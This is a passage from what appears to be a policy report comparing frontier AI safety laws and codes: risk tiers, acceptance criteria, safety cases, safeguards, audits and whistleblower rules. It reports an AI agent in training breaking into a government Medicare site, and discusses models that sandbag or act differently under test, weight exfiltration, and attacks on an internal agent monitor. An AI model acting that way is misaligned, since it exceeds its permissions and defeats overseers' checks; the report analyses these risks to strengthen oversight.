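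The code requires both. For each of the four named risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on capabilities. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so that the developer decides what to do about a more dangerous model before it has one. In its framework, the developer must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when it will reach the next one. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why that method is sound. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it may not simply carry on with development, release or use.

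The developer must also apply a safety margin that allows for abilities the tests missed, improvements made after the assessment, and safeguards that users bypass. For example, a developer whose hacking tier begins at 60% on some benchmark might treat any score above 45% as having reached that tier. The code does not specify the size of the margin.

Companies have begun to follow this pattern in their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how to identify, analyse and accept systemic risk, in the same order as the code, and has tiers for the same four risks. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework is built around the capability levels at which a model becomes dangerous without further safeguards, and in some domains it now has a second set, called tracked capability levels.

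A company could fill in every heading of such a framework and still leave the risk too high. In November 2025, METR published a template for these frameworks, drawn mainly from the EU code, with example wording for developers to adapt, but said it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels" (METR, 2025). A legislator should therefore require both the criterion and the reasons for it.

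### When assessment is due, and what reopens it

A full assessment takes weeks, and a developer may produce several versions of a model in that time. The code therefore calls for a full assessment before the developer puts the model on the market, and lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points throughout the model's life. The developer chooses the trigger points and must justify them. They can depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development, the number of people with access, or the model's "affordances", meaning the tools and permissions it has.

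Affordances are easy to overlook, and they mattered in the Medicare incident, where OpenAI's agent was still in training and had no customers. A rule that applied only before release, or only after a set amount of computing, might have had no effect on it. An invented clause that would have applied could read:

> A developer must assess a frontier model before it first lets the model use the internet, run code outside a sealed test environment, or work for more than an hour without supervision.

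Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The Act does not define "extensively", so a company could argue that 30 engineers using one agent does not qualify, even though that is enough to break into a government website. The framework must separately cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight, and this requirement is not limited to extensive use.

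Qiao and colleagues recommend that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set the thresholds in advance, and keep the means to take over from the model or shut it down. Setting thresholds in advance takes almost no effort and makes a large difference, because a team that has already seen a score of 62% will find plausible reasons to set the threshold at 65%.

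A developer also has to revisit its assessment when the facts change. Under the code, it must update its report on a model, and if necessary assess the model again, once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. Further training or new tools may have made the model more capable, people may be using it in new ways, or there may have been a serious incident or a near miss. Better test methods can also show that earlier tests understated the risk. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

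The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" lets the company decide whether to reopen an assessment, and it has little incentive to reopen a favourable one. Fixed triggers are cruder but harder to dispute. A statute could list a few events that always reopen an assessment, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, and use the general test for everything else.

### An example with numbers

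All the figures in this example are invented. A developer is assessing whether its model would raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes at least $1 billion in damage in a given country. It begins with the baseline, the yearly chance of such an attack without the model, which its experts put at 2%. They expect such an attack to cost $3 billion on average. Such baselines depend on records of past losses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a study of global cybercrime damages that is meant to serve as a baseline.

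The next step is to estimate the multiplier, the factor by which the model raises the baseline. The developer runs a trial in which 40 teams try to break into a mock network without the model and 40 try with it. Six teams succeed without it and 12 with it, so the model seems to double the rate of success. But the trial is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.8, which would mean that the model slightly hinders attackers, to 4.8. Real attackers also face obstacles that the trial left out, such as the fear of arrest. The experts end up with three cases.

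| Case | Weight | Multiplier | Yearly chance of an attack | Added chance | Added expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 25% | 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 50% | 1.5 | 3% | 1 point | $30 million |
| High | 25% | 4 | 8% | 6 points | $180 million |

The last column is the added chance times $3 billion. Averaged over the three cases by their weights, the expected harm from the model is

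0.25 × 0 + 0.50 × 30 + 0.25 × 180 = $60 million a year.

Two reasonable acceptance criteria can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Under the first, the model may add at most $100 million a year in expected damage. It adds $60 million, so the developer may release it. Under the second, the model may not raise the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 3 percentage points in any of the cases. It raises the chance by 6 points in the high case, so the developer may not release it. To pass, the model would need safeguards that cut the high multiplier from 4 to 2.5, which means removing half of its extra effect.

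The model and the evidence are the same in both decisions. The first criterion treats a small chance of disaster as equal to a modest loss every year. The second protects better against disaster but gives a lot of power to whoever writes the most pessimistic case. A statute that requires developers to keep risk "acceptable" but has no rule on how to treat uncertainty permits either criterion.

If the law asked for the developer's "best estimate", the company could report the middle case and an expected harm of $30 million. That is half the true average, because three quarters of the expected damage comes from the high case, which the experts think is only 25% likely. The law also has to specify the baseline. Otherwise, a developer could include a rival's equally capable model in it and report a multiplier close to 1.

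A developer would also like to weigh the model's benefits against the $60 million. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group, recommends considering benefits once the potential harms are understood. This order is sensible because an early, generous estimate of the benefits can make a thorough look at the harms seem unnecessary. If a model earns billions, an expected harm of this size will almost always look small beside the benefits. But the developer earns that money while the hospitals would bear the losses from the attack, which is a reason to cap the risk regardless of revenue.

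### If the probabilities are guesses

Many engineers will object that the example does not justify a figure like $60 million. The country may never have suffered such an attack, so the 2% is a judgement. The trial measured a few dozen teams on a mock network, and the weights of 25%, 50% and 25% are opinions. Ziosi and colleagues largely support this objection. They find unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, including estimating likelihood and severity and deciding what risk to accept, and they attribute part of the trouble to a lack of stable scientific consensus. Loss of control is even harder to assess. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed US framework, points out that metrics for this risk do not yet exist, and neither do the evaluation methods on which the framework's most important requirements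 depend.

One reply is to use ordered tiers instead of probabilities. Experts who cannot agree whether a model raises the chance of an attack by one percentage point or six may readily agree that a model that can break into networks on its own is more dangerous than one that can only explain how. Tiers require only that ranking, and a developer can attach stronger safeguards to each higher tier. Tiers work well for deciding which models need more care but less well for deciding which to withhold, because whoever draws the line between "release with safeguards" and "do not release" is still making a judgement about probability, without writing it down.

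A developer that knows its tests have missed abilities in the past can add a safety margin by acting as though the model were somewhat more capable than its score suggests. The size of the margin is hard to set because AI developers have only a few years of experience with models that change constantly, whereas civil engineers can rely on long experience of how beams fail. The best a regulator can do at present may be to make companies record how wrong their earlier assessments were, and to widen the margin when they were badly wrong.

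The most ambitious reply is what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The developer states a claim, such as "this model will not enable a criminal group to shut down a hospital network", and breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true. These might be that the model can't do the crucial step, that filters stop it from helping, or that the company would notice and cut off the user in time. Each smaller claim has its own evidence, which a reviewer can challenge. The decision doesn't have to rest on a single probability, and if one claim turns out to be wrong, everyone can see what depended on it.

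Safety cases can fail badly when the people writing them start by assuming the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had recently received a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A developer with a launch date has at least as strong a reason to assume its model is safe. A legislator who requires safety cases should also require a section on the best evidence against the safety claim, preferably by someone who didn't write the rest.

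Another objection is that a model may detect when it is being tested and behave better, or seem less capable, than in real use. Tiers do not solve this problem because they depend on the same tests. Margins help a little. A safety argument helps more, provided that at least one of its claims would hold even if the test results were wrong, for instance because the model has no internet access.

These replies make the assessment more honest, but they don't supply the missing probabilities. Rough numbers are still worth writing down, since an official can ask where a baseline of 2% came from and how the decision would change if it were 4%.

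### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

SB 53 leaves the choice to the developer, which must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities but does not have to justify how much risk they allow. The case for this is that companies know their own models best and can change a poor criterion within days, but companies vary widely in how carefully they work. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a set of grades from an advocacy group, ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment for its broad tests and its work with outside testers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. Under a law that accepts each company's own criterion, how well the public is protected depends on which company builds the dangerous model.

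In the EU, a developer can propose a criterion, which a regulator then reviews. A company that follows the code sends the Commission's AI Office its framework and, for each model, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can ask for more evidence or require changes. US senators have discussed a looser approach. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

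Review keeps the company's expertise and adds a reviewer who has no launch date to meet. But the regulator starts from the company's number. If the developer of the hacking model proposes a ceiling of $100 million a year, the official has to explain why it should be $50 million, and has no obvious way to do so without a public standard. The company can point out that a competitor was allowed $120 million. Regulators can protect themselves to some extent by publishing their decisions, so that each one becomes a precedent, and by checking every framework against the same list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows that such a list is practical by assessing twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

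The third possibility is for the government to set the level. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal from November, describes how this might work. The standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would define a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched the level.

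The proposal draws on two existing systems. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from a release would reach. US biosafety levels, from 1 to 4, match laboratory practices and equipment to increasingly dangerous microbes. Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels for its own policy in 2023, so the proposal would in a sense take a company's approach and have officials define the levels. According to the proposal, nothing else works without a common scale, because regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts are less certain when they decide who is liable.

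That argument is strong, but the comparison with nuclear material is weaker than it looks. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a gram of it stays equally dangerous from one week to the next. AI has no comparable unit, and a model can become more dangerous overnight when someone connects it to better tools. Biosafety is a closer match because it relies on expert judgement about each microbe and procedure, though microbiologists usually have long experience of the microbes they classify. The six-month deadline also seems very short. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the methods for the framework it reviewed to take several years to build. The agencies could probably publish a scale for cyberattacks on time, because there are tests and incidents to work from, but a scale for loss of control would consist mostly of verbal descriptions.

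Governments elsewhere have started to write scales too. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the new edition of China's guidance, has an appendix on principles for grading AI risks, although developers don't have to follow it.

A government can also decide what risk is acceptable without disclosing its standard. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, cites an export control directive of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example of opaque and ad hoc decisions. An undisclosed standard lets officials stop a product, which is the main drawback of government control, without providing the main benefit, a publicly known rule that developers can design their safeguards to meet.

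For now, the rules should probably differ by type of risk. The legislature can define the harms in the statute and require the regulator to publish tiers and a ceiling for the harms that assessors can partly measure, currently cyberattacks and help with weapons. Developers would still do the analysis and propose the safeguards. For loss of control, where an official ceiling would be arbitrary, the developer can propose its own criterion with a safety argument, and the regulator can approve or reject it in a published decision. At least one developer might accept much of this, since Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that companies should have to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and answer to the government for the results.

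## Writing the duties on safeguards, security and company governance

A risk assessment protects people only if the developer acts on it, so a bill has to specify what the developer must do about the risks it finds, who in the company is responsible for that work, and what outsiders may see. The table compares the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315.

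| Duty | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Keep risk acceptable and withstand attack | Describe an approach and follow it | Describe it "in detail" and follow it | As California, from 2028 |
| Security of weights | Set a goal and carry out listed measures | Describe practices and follow them | As California, in detail | As California, from 2028 |
| Internal use | Continue only if the risk is acceptable | Describe how the company manages the risk; send summaries to the state | As California, but the state must agree any other schedule than quarterly | As New York |
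| Responsible people | Assign four roles, including oversight by the board or a similar body | Describe "internal governance practices" | As California, in detail | As California, and an auditor examines the power of senior staff |
| Records | Ten years after release | Five years for text behind redactions | As California | As California, plus audit reports |
| Publication | Summaries where needed; full text to the AI Office | Framework and model reports, with redactions | As California | As California, plus audit findings |
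| Staff who speak up | Examples of good practice | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel | Nothing in the Act | Protections from 2027 |

The EU code mostly sets results that a developer must achieve, while the three states mostly require the developer to describe its practices and then follow them.

### Safeguards that match the danger

Under the code, safeguards must withstand attempts to break them, for example by rewording a forbidden request or retraining the model until it stops refusing. They must also suit the way the developer releases the model, since a filter on the developer's servers doesn't cover copies that people download and run themselves. The code's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, monitoring requests and answers, and opening access in stages. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer may have to hold back, restrict or withdraw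 the model.

A drafter who wants to put a number on this has to be careful about what the number measures. Suppose the imaginary hacking model has a filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests. An attacker who tries 500 different wordings gets at least one through with a probability of

1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993,

if each attempt is independent. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, and the attacker can't open another, the figure is

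1 − 0.99^5 = 0.049.

The same filter fails almost always in one case and about one time in 20 in the other. A legal target should therefore apply to all the safeguards together. For example, it could set the minimum time a skilled team would need to get the forbidden help. Companies have not set such targets voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no developer that stated a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

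### Securing the weights and containing internal use

Filters don't stop a thief who copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Under the code, the developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, then carries out a list of measures. It must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt them, review at least every six months who has access to them, and run background checks on those people. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is a good model for a statute, because an inspector can check a register quickly and a company with an unusual computer system can still comply.

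The goal itself is looser. It must cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, but it has to cover foreign intelligence services only if the developer expects them to attack. A national law could name those services explicitly. The code also drops the security duty for any model less capable than one the public can already download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

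The three states require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. In the frameworks that the scoring study examined, Amazon's description filled nearly three pages and named its encryption standards, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Both might satisfy California's requirement, but New York requires the description to be "in detail", which gives its regulator a reason to reject xAI's.

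Internal use needs its own limits. The code requires sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. That would not necessarily have prevented the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI's agent broke into someone else's system. The code's general rule, that a developer may use a model only if the risk is acceptable, might have covered it, but an engineer setting up a training run needs something more definite. An invented clause could read:

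> A developer must not connect an unreleased frontier model to the internet unless it limits the sites the model can reach, records what the model does there, and has a person on duty who can disconnect it at once.

Developers will object that an agent limited to a short list of sites learns little about the open web. A regulator could let them replace the list with closer monitoring, but should still require a person on duty.

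### Who can stop the work

The code's four roles (overseers, risk owners, an independent monitor and auditors) closely match the governance structure that Campos and colleagues recommend. A developer is presumed to comply if, among other things, a board committee or an independent body acts as overseer and the executives who run research and products are the risk owners. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to forget, but a safety team needs it to run tests.

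None of the four has an express right to halt a training run, and the state laws do not create one either. Illinois comes closest, because the General Assembly's text has the auditor assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The audit report should therefore show whether a safety chief has real power or only a title.

Few companies had filled the gap themselves. The scoring study found only one dedicated risk executive described in any detail, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends what to do about a risky model, but the company's leaders may decide without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review such decisions, and the board can reverse them. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on board-level risk committees. The White House accord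 of September 2026 asks its signatories to have such a committee.

A statute could require each developer to name to the regulator one executive with the power to stop training, internal use or a release immediately. Only the board could lift the stop, and it would have to give written reasons. A false alarm during a large training run would be expensive, but that risk is worth accepting because the board can lift a mistaken stop within a day. It is harder to prevent a chief executive from appointing somebody who never raises an alarm. Requiring a board vote to appoint or dismiss the named executive would help somewhat.

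### Records and publication

Under the code, a developer keeps its descriptions of the model, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. It also keeps track of its key decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office. SB 53 requires a company to retain only the text it redacts. This is a serious omission, because OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old records of its training and evaluation runs, and a company that had deleted such records would have found nothing. A bill should include logs of agents' actions in the records a developer must keep.

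European and Californian disclosure rules differ in how much regulators and the public see. In Europe, the AI Office gets the full framework within five business days of its approval, and the full report on each model by the time of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. In California, the public gets the framework itself. Companies may redact it to protect trade secrets or security, and SB 53 does not require them to send the redacted passages to the state.

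A legislator can combine the better half of each approach by requiring companies to give the regulator the full text and everyone else a redacted version rather than a summary. With both versions, the regulator can see whether a company is using "trade secrets" to hide a bad test result. Companies will worry about leaks, with some reason, because a full security plan would help an attacker. The regulator could therefore read the most sensitive parts on the company's premises.

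California's SB 53 has another rule worth copying. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### Staff who speak up

Employees often know about a problem months before a regulator does. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any director accused in a report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear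 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The protection is strong but narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which might leave out the engineers who build the agents. These employees are protected only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem.

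If a safety tester at OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach in June and emailed the Australian government, SB 53 would not have protected the tester, because it does not cover reports to foreign governments. Even a report to California's attorney general might not have qualified as a warning of catastrophic risk, since the damage was small. SB 53 would have protected that report if the tester had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken its own framework, so a vaguer framework also gives staff less protection. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, may fill some of these gaps.

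New York's Act has no section on whistleblowers. Illinois's law creates confidential channels and protections for staff, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). They start in January 2027, a year before the framework duty, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. In the EU, the code lists non-retaliation only as a sign of a healthy risk culture and otherwise relies on the whistleblower directive. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting said that legal protection was still limited and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel that accepts anonymous reports.

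### Scoring what companies promise

A law that makes companies follow their own safety frameworks is only as good as those frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the risk management organisation SaferAI, scores them on 65 criteria. The criteria are grouped into the four parts of the risk management cycle, and each part counts for a quarter of the total. Within each part, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it fully meets, with intermediate scores of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

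Anthropic came first with

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34%.

OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part | Median | Best answers combined | A particularly weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | 47% | Searching for unknown kinds of risk: no company above 10% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | Defining tolerable risk: every company below 25% |
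| Treatment | 21% | 54% | Safeguards against loss of control: median 6% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | A dedicated risk executive: median 0% |

The last row is the most useful to a legislator. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk officers and audit functions for decades, and some AI developers already promise parts of the same structure, so a law could now require all developers to have it. Risk analysis has the lowest combined score, possibly because nobody has yet developed good methods for it, and a legal duty cannot create them.

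The low totals should be treated with some caution. The researchers scored companies on their published promises, not their conduct, so a company scores well if it has a detailed framework but ignores it, and a careful company scores badly if its framework is brief. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the scoring study, so the scores measure how closely companies match one group's ideal. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

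The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), published in November 2025, compares the EU code's measures with the policies of eight companies but lists frameworks for only five, with none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The institute's summer 2026 index is more recent, but it grades safety work as a whole, so its grades do not update these percentages.

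### When a company rewrites its framework

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost points. In February 2025 xAI had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to tell law enforcement "immediately" about certain dangers. By August it had dropped the testing promise and said it "may notify" the authorities. Google DeepMind replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function" and added a provision for weighing its risks against those of competitors' models. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, but acknowledged that the companies' practices might not have changed.

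Anthropic's revision went further and was more open, with its reasoning published at length. In February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company removed its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. It mainly argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. The previous version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had an equally dangerous model without such safeguards.

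Critics did not accept this. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said it was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A simpler objection is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and a race with competitors is the most predictable reason that it would. Anthropic may still be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but that would be a reason to put the duty to stop into law, so that it binds competitors as well.

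California's SB 53 requires little of a developer that changes its framework. A large developer must publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. New York and Illinois have the same rule. The Act does not define a good justification, and it gives no official the power to reject a bad one. Suppose a company deletes a promise on 1 March, releases a model on 5 March that would have broken it, and publishes the new text on 31 March. The company has met the deadline, but the Act does not settle which version was in force on 5 March, so it is unclear whether the release broke the framework.

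SB 53 may not apply to a promise like Anthropic's. In December 2025 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the SaferAI researchers judged less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy. If SB 53 covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic could drop a pledge from the Responsible Scaling Policy without having to explain the change to California.

The EU code requires more. When a signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the complete new text within five business days of approving it. The new version must be at least as good as the state of the art. At least once a year, the signatory must also assess whether its framework is adequate and list any occasions when it did not follow the framework. Most importantly, the rule against going ahead with an unacceptable risk is in the code itself, so no signatory can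 remove it. A company could still loosen its definition of "acceptable", and the AI Office would then have to argue that the new definition is wrong.

### Broken promises and missed standards

A rough sum shows how large the incentive to write vague promises can be. Say a developer is considering a promise of 200 hours of expert testing before each release, and expects to manage it nine times out of ten. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the promise costs the developer up to

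0.1 × $1 million = $100,000

per release in expected fines. If it promises "appropriate testing" instead, the expected fine is close to zero, even if its testers work exactly the same hours. A company with revenue above $500 million can easily afford $100,000, but its lawyers will also think about the headlines and the lawsuits that could follow an official finding.

A public standard removes most of this incentive. If the law requires 100 hours of testing, a developer is liable for doing less whatever it wrote in its framework, so it gains nothing from vague drafting. But officials have to choose the number and may choose the wrong one, and some companies will stop testing once they reach it. Company promises can take effect on the same day as the law and can cover dangers that no official has thought of. They are a reasonable way to begin, but the law should not rely on them alone in the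 long run.

The two kinds of liability can work together. The regulator would set minimum standards, starting with governance and security, drawing on the best of what companies already promise. A company could promise more without risking a fine for falling short, as long as it admitted the shortfall. If it hid one, a rule like California's ban on misleading statements would apply. This gives up some enforcement, since a company could miss its own higher target every time and face only embarrassment, but it makes ambitious promises less risky to publish.

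The law also needs a rule for when companies rewrite their safety frameworks. The rule could be that a weaker framework takes effect only 60 days after the company publishes it, and that the old version governs any model released before then. The regulator could waive the delay when a company needs to drop a test that has proved useless. Australia's planned duty to publish a safety framework will need a rule like this, but it first needs a plain statement that companies must follow what they publish. The government's announcement did not include one.

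## Checking developers' claims

A regulator with a developer's framework and test results still has to check whether they are accurate. Australia plans to require independent evaluation of developers' models, which could mean two people reading reports for a week or a team attacking the model for three months. These checks need different access and can prove different things, so the bill has to specify which one it requires.

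### Reading, auditing and testing

| Check | Access it needs | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of documents | Unredacted risk reports and the data behind them | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence that the developer left out or got wrong |
| External audit of processes | Staff, logs, internal messages and board papers | Whether the developer did what it promised | Whether the promise was good enough |
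| Direct testing of models | The model without its filters, its written reasoning, computing power and time | That the model can do at least what it did in the test | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out or the model concealed |

Reviewing a developer's documents takes the fewest resources of any check, and it can still find real faults. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer with only the company's documents could not have corrected the argument in this way. METR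 has also acknowledged that its review practices would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

A process auditor interviews staff and compares a company's internal records with its public promises. Such an audit can fail badly if the auditor never examines the product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certification body approved its quality system. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

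A good auditor tests safeguards as well as confirming that they exist. METR's *Updates* page describes how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which an audit that only checked whether OpenAI had a monitoring system would have missed.

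Direct testing can prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. If testers fail to get a model to break into a mock network, the model may be incapable, the testers may lack skill, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to check the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could mislead. The test therefore still relied partly on OpenAI's word. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning.

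Government teams use much the same methods to test models before release, usually with the developer's consent. They can also draw on classified knowledge, for instance about nuclear weapons, that a private firm may not have. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require such testing above a compute threshold, through a Department of Energy programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, would offer testing but not require it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. When testing is voluntary, the developer controls how long the testers have, because it can hand over the model late and keep the launch date.

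### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 does not require an audit. A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, and its transparency report must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could lawfully say so in its report. New York's amended RAISE Act has much the same two requirements, and Morrison Foerster confirms that it does not require an audit either.

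Illinois is the exception, because SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party for an annual audit from 1 January 2028. The Act also sets rules for the auditor's access, the audit report, how long the company keeps the results and what it publishes, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

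DLA Piper (2026) calls this an audit of AI models, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) more accurately describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance, since the Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly describes the Act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, though the auditor still mostly verifies commitments that the company chose to make.

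### Who appoints the auditor, and what the auditor decides

Without accreditation, a developer could hire an inexperienced auditor biased in its favour. California began to address this in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations.

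Under an earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813, a commission would have set minimum standards tied to existing law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. In the enacted version, much depends on who sits in the working groups. Virginia is at an earlier stage, since its HB 797 only commissions a study of licensing. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, none of these measures requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. California is accrediting auditors before it requires audits, which is sensible if the requirement follows.

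Who selects and pays the auditor probably affects the auditor's honesty more than any other choice. The risk of ruin did not keep Arthur Andersen honest when it audited Enron, which in 2000 paid it slightly more for consulting than for auditing. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms and cites Andersen's collapse after the Enron fraud to argue that a single fraud can destroy one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment with the auditors of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported much more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. A legislator could copy this fairly directly by having the regulator assign auditors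 from the register and pay them out of a levy on developers.

Voluntary arrangements solve the problem less reliably. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in it and not depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can displease Anthropic without risking its funding. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that formed a business group with it in December 2025 to sell Anthropic's models to companies. Accenture may do the work well, but regulators applying a serious statutory independence rule would have to decide whether it qualifies.

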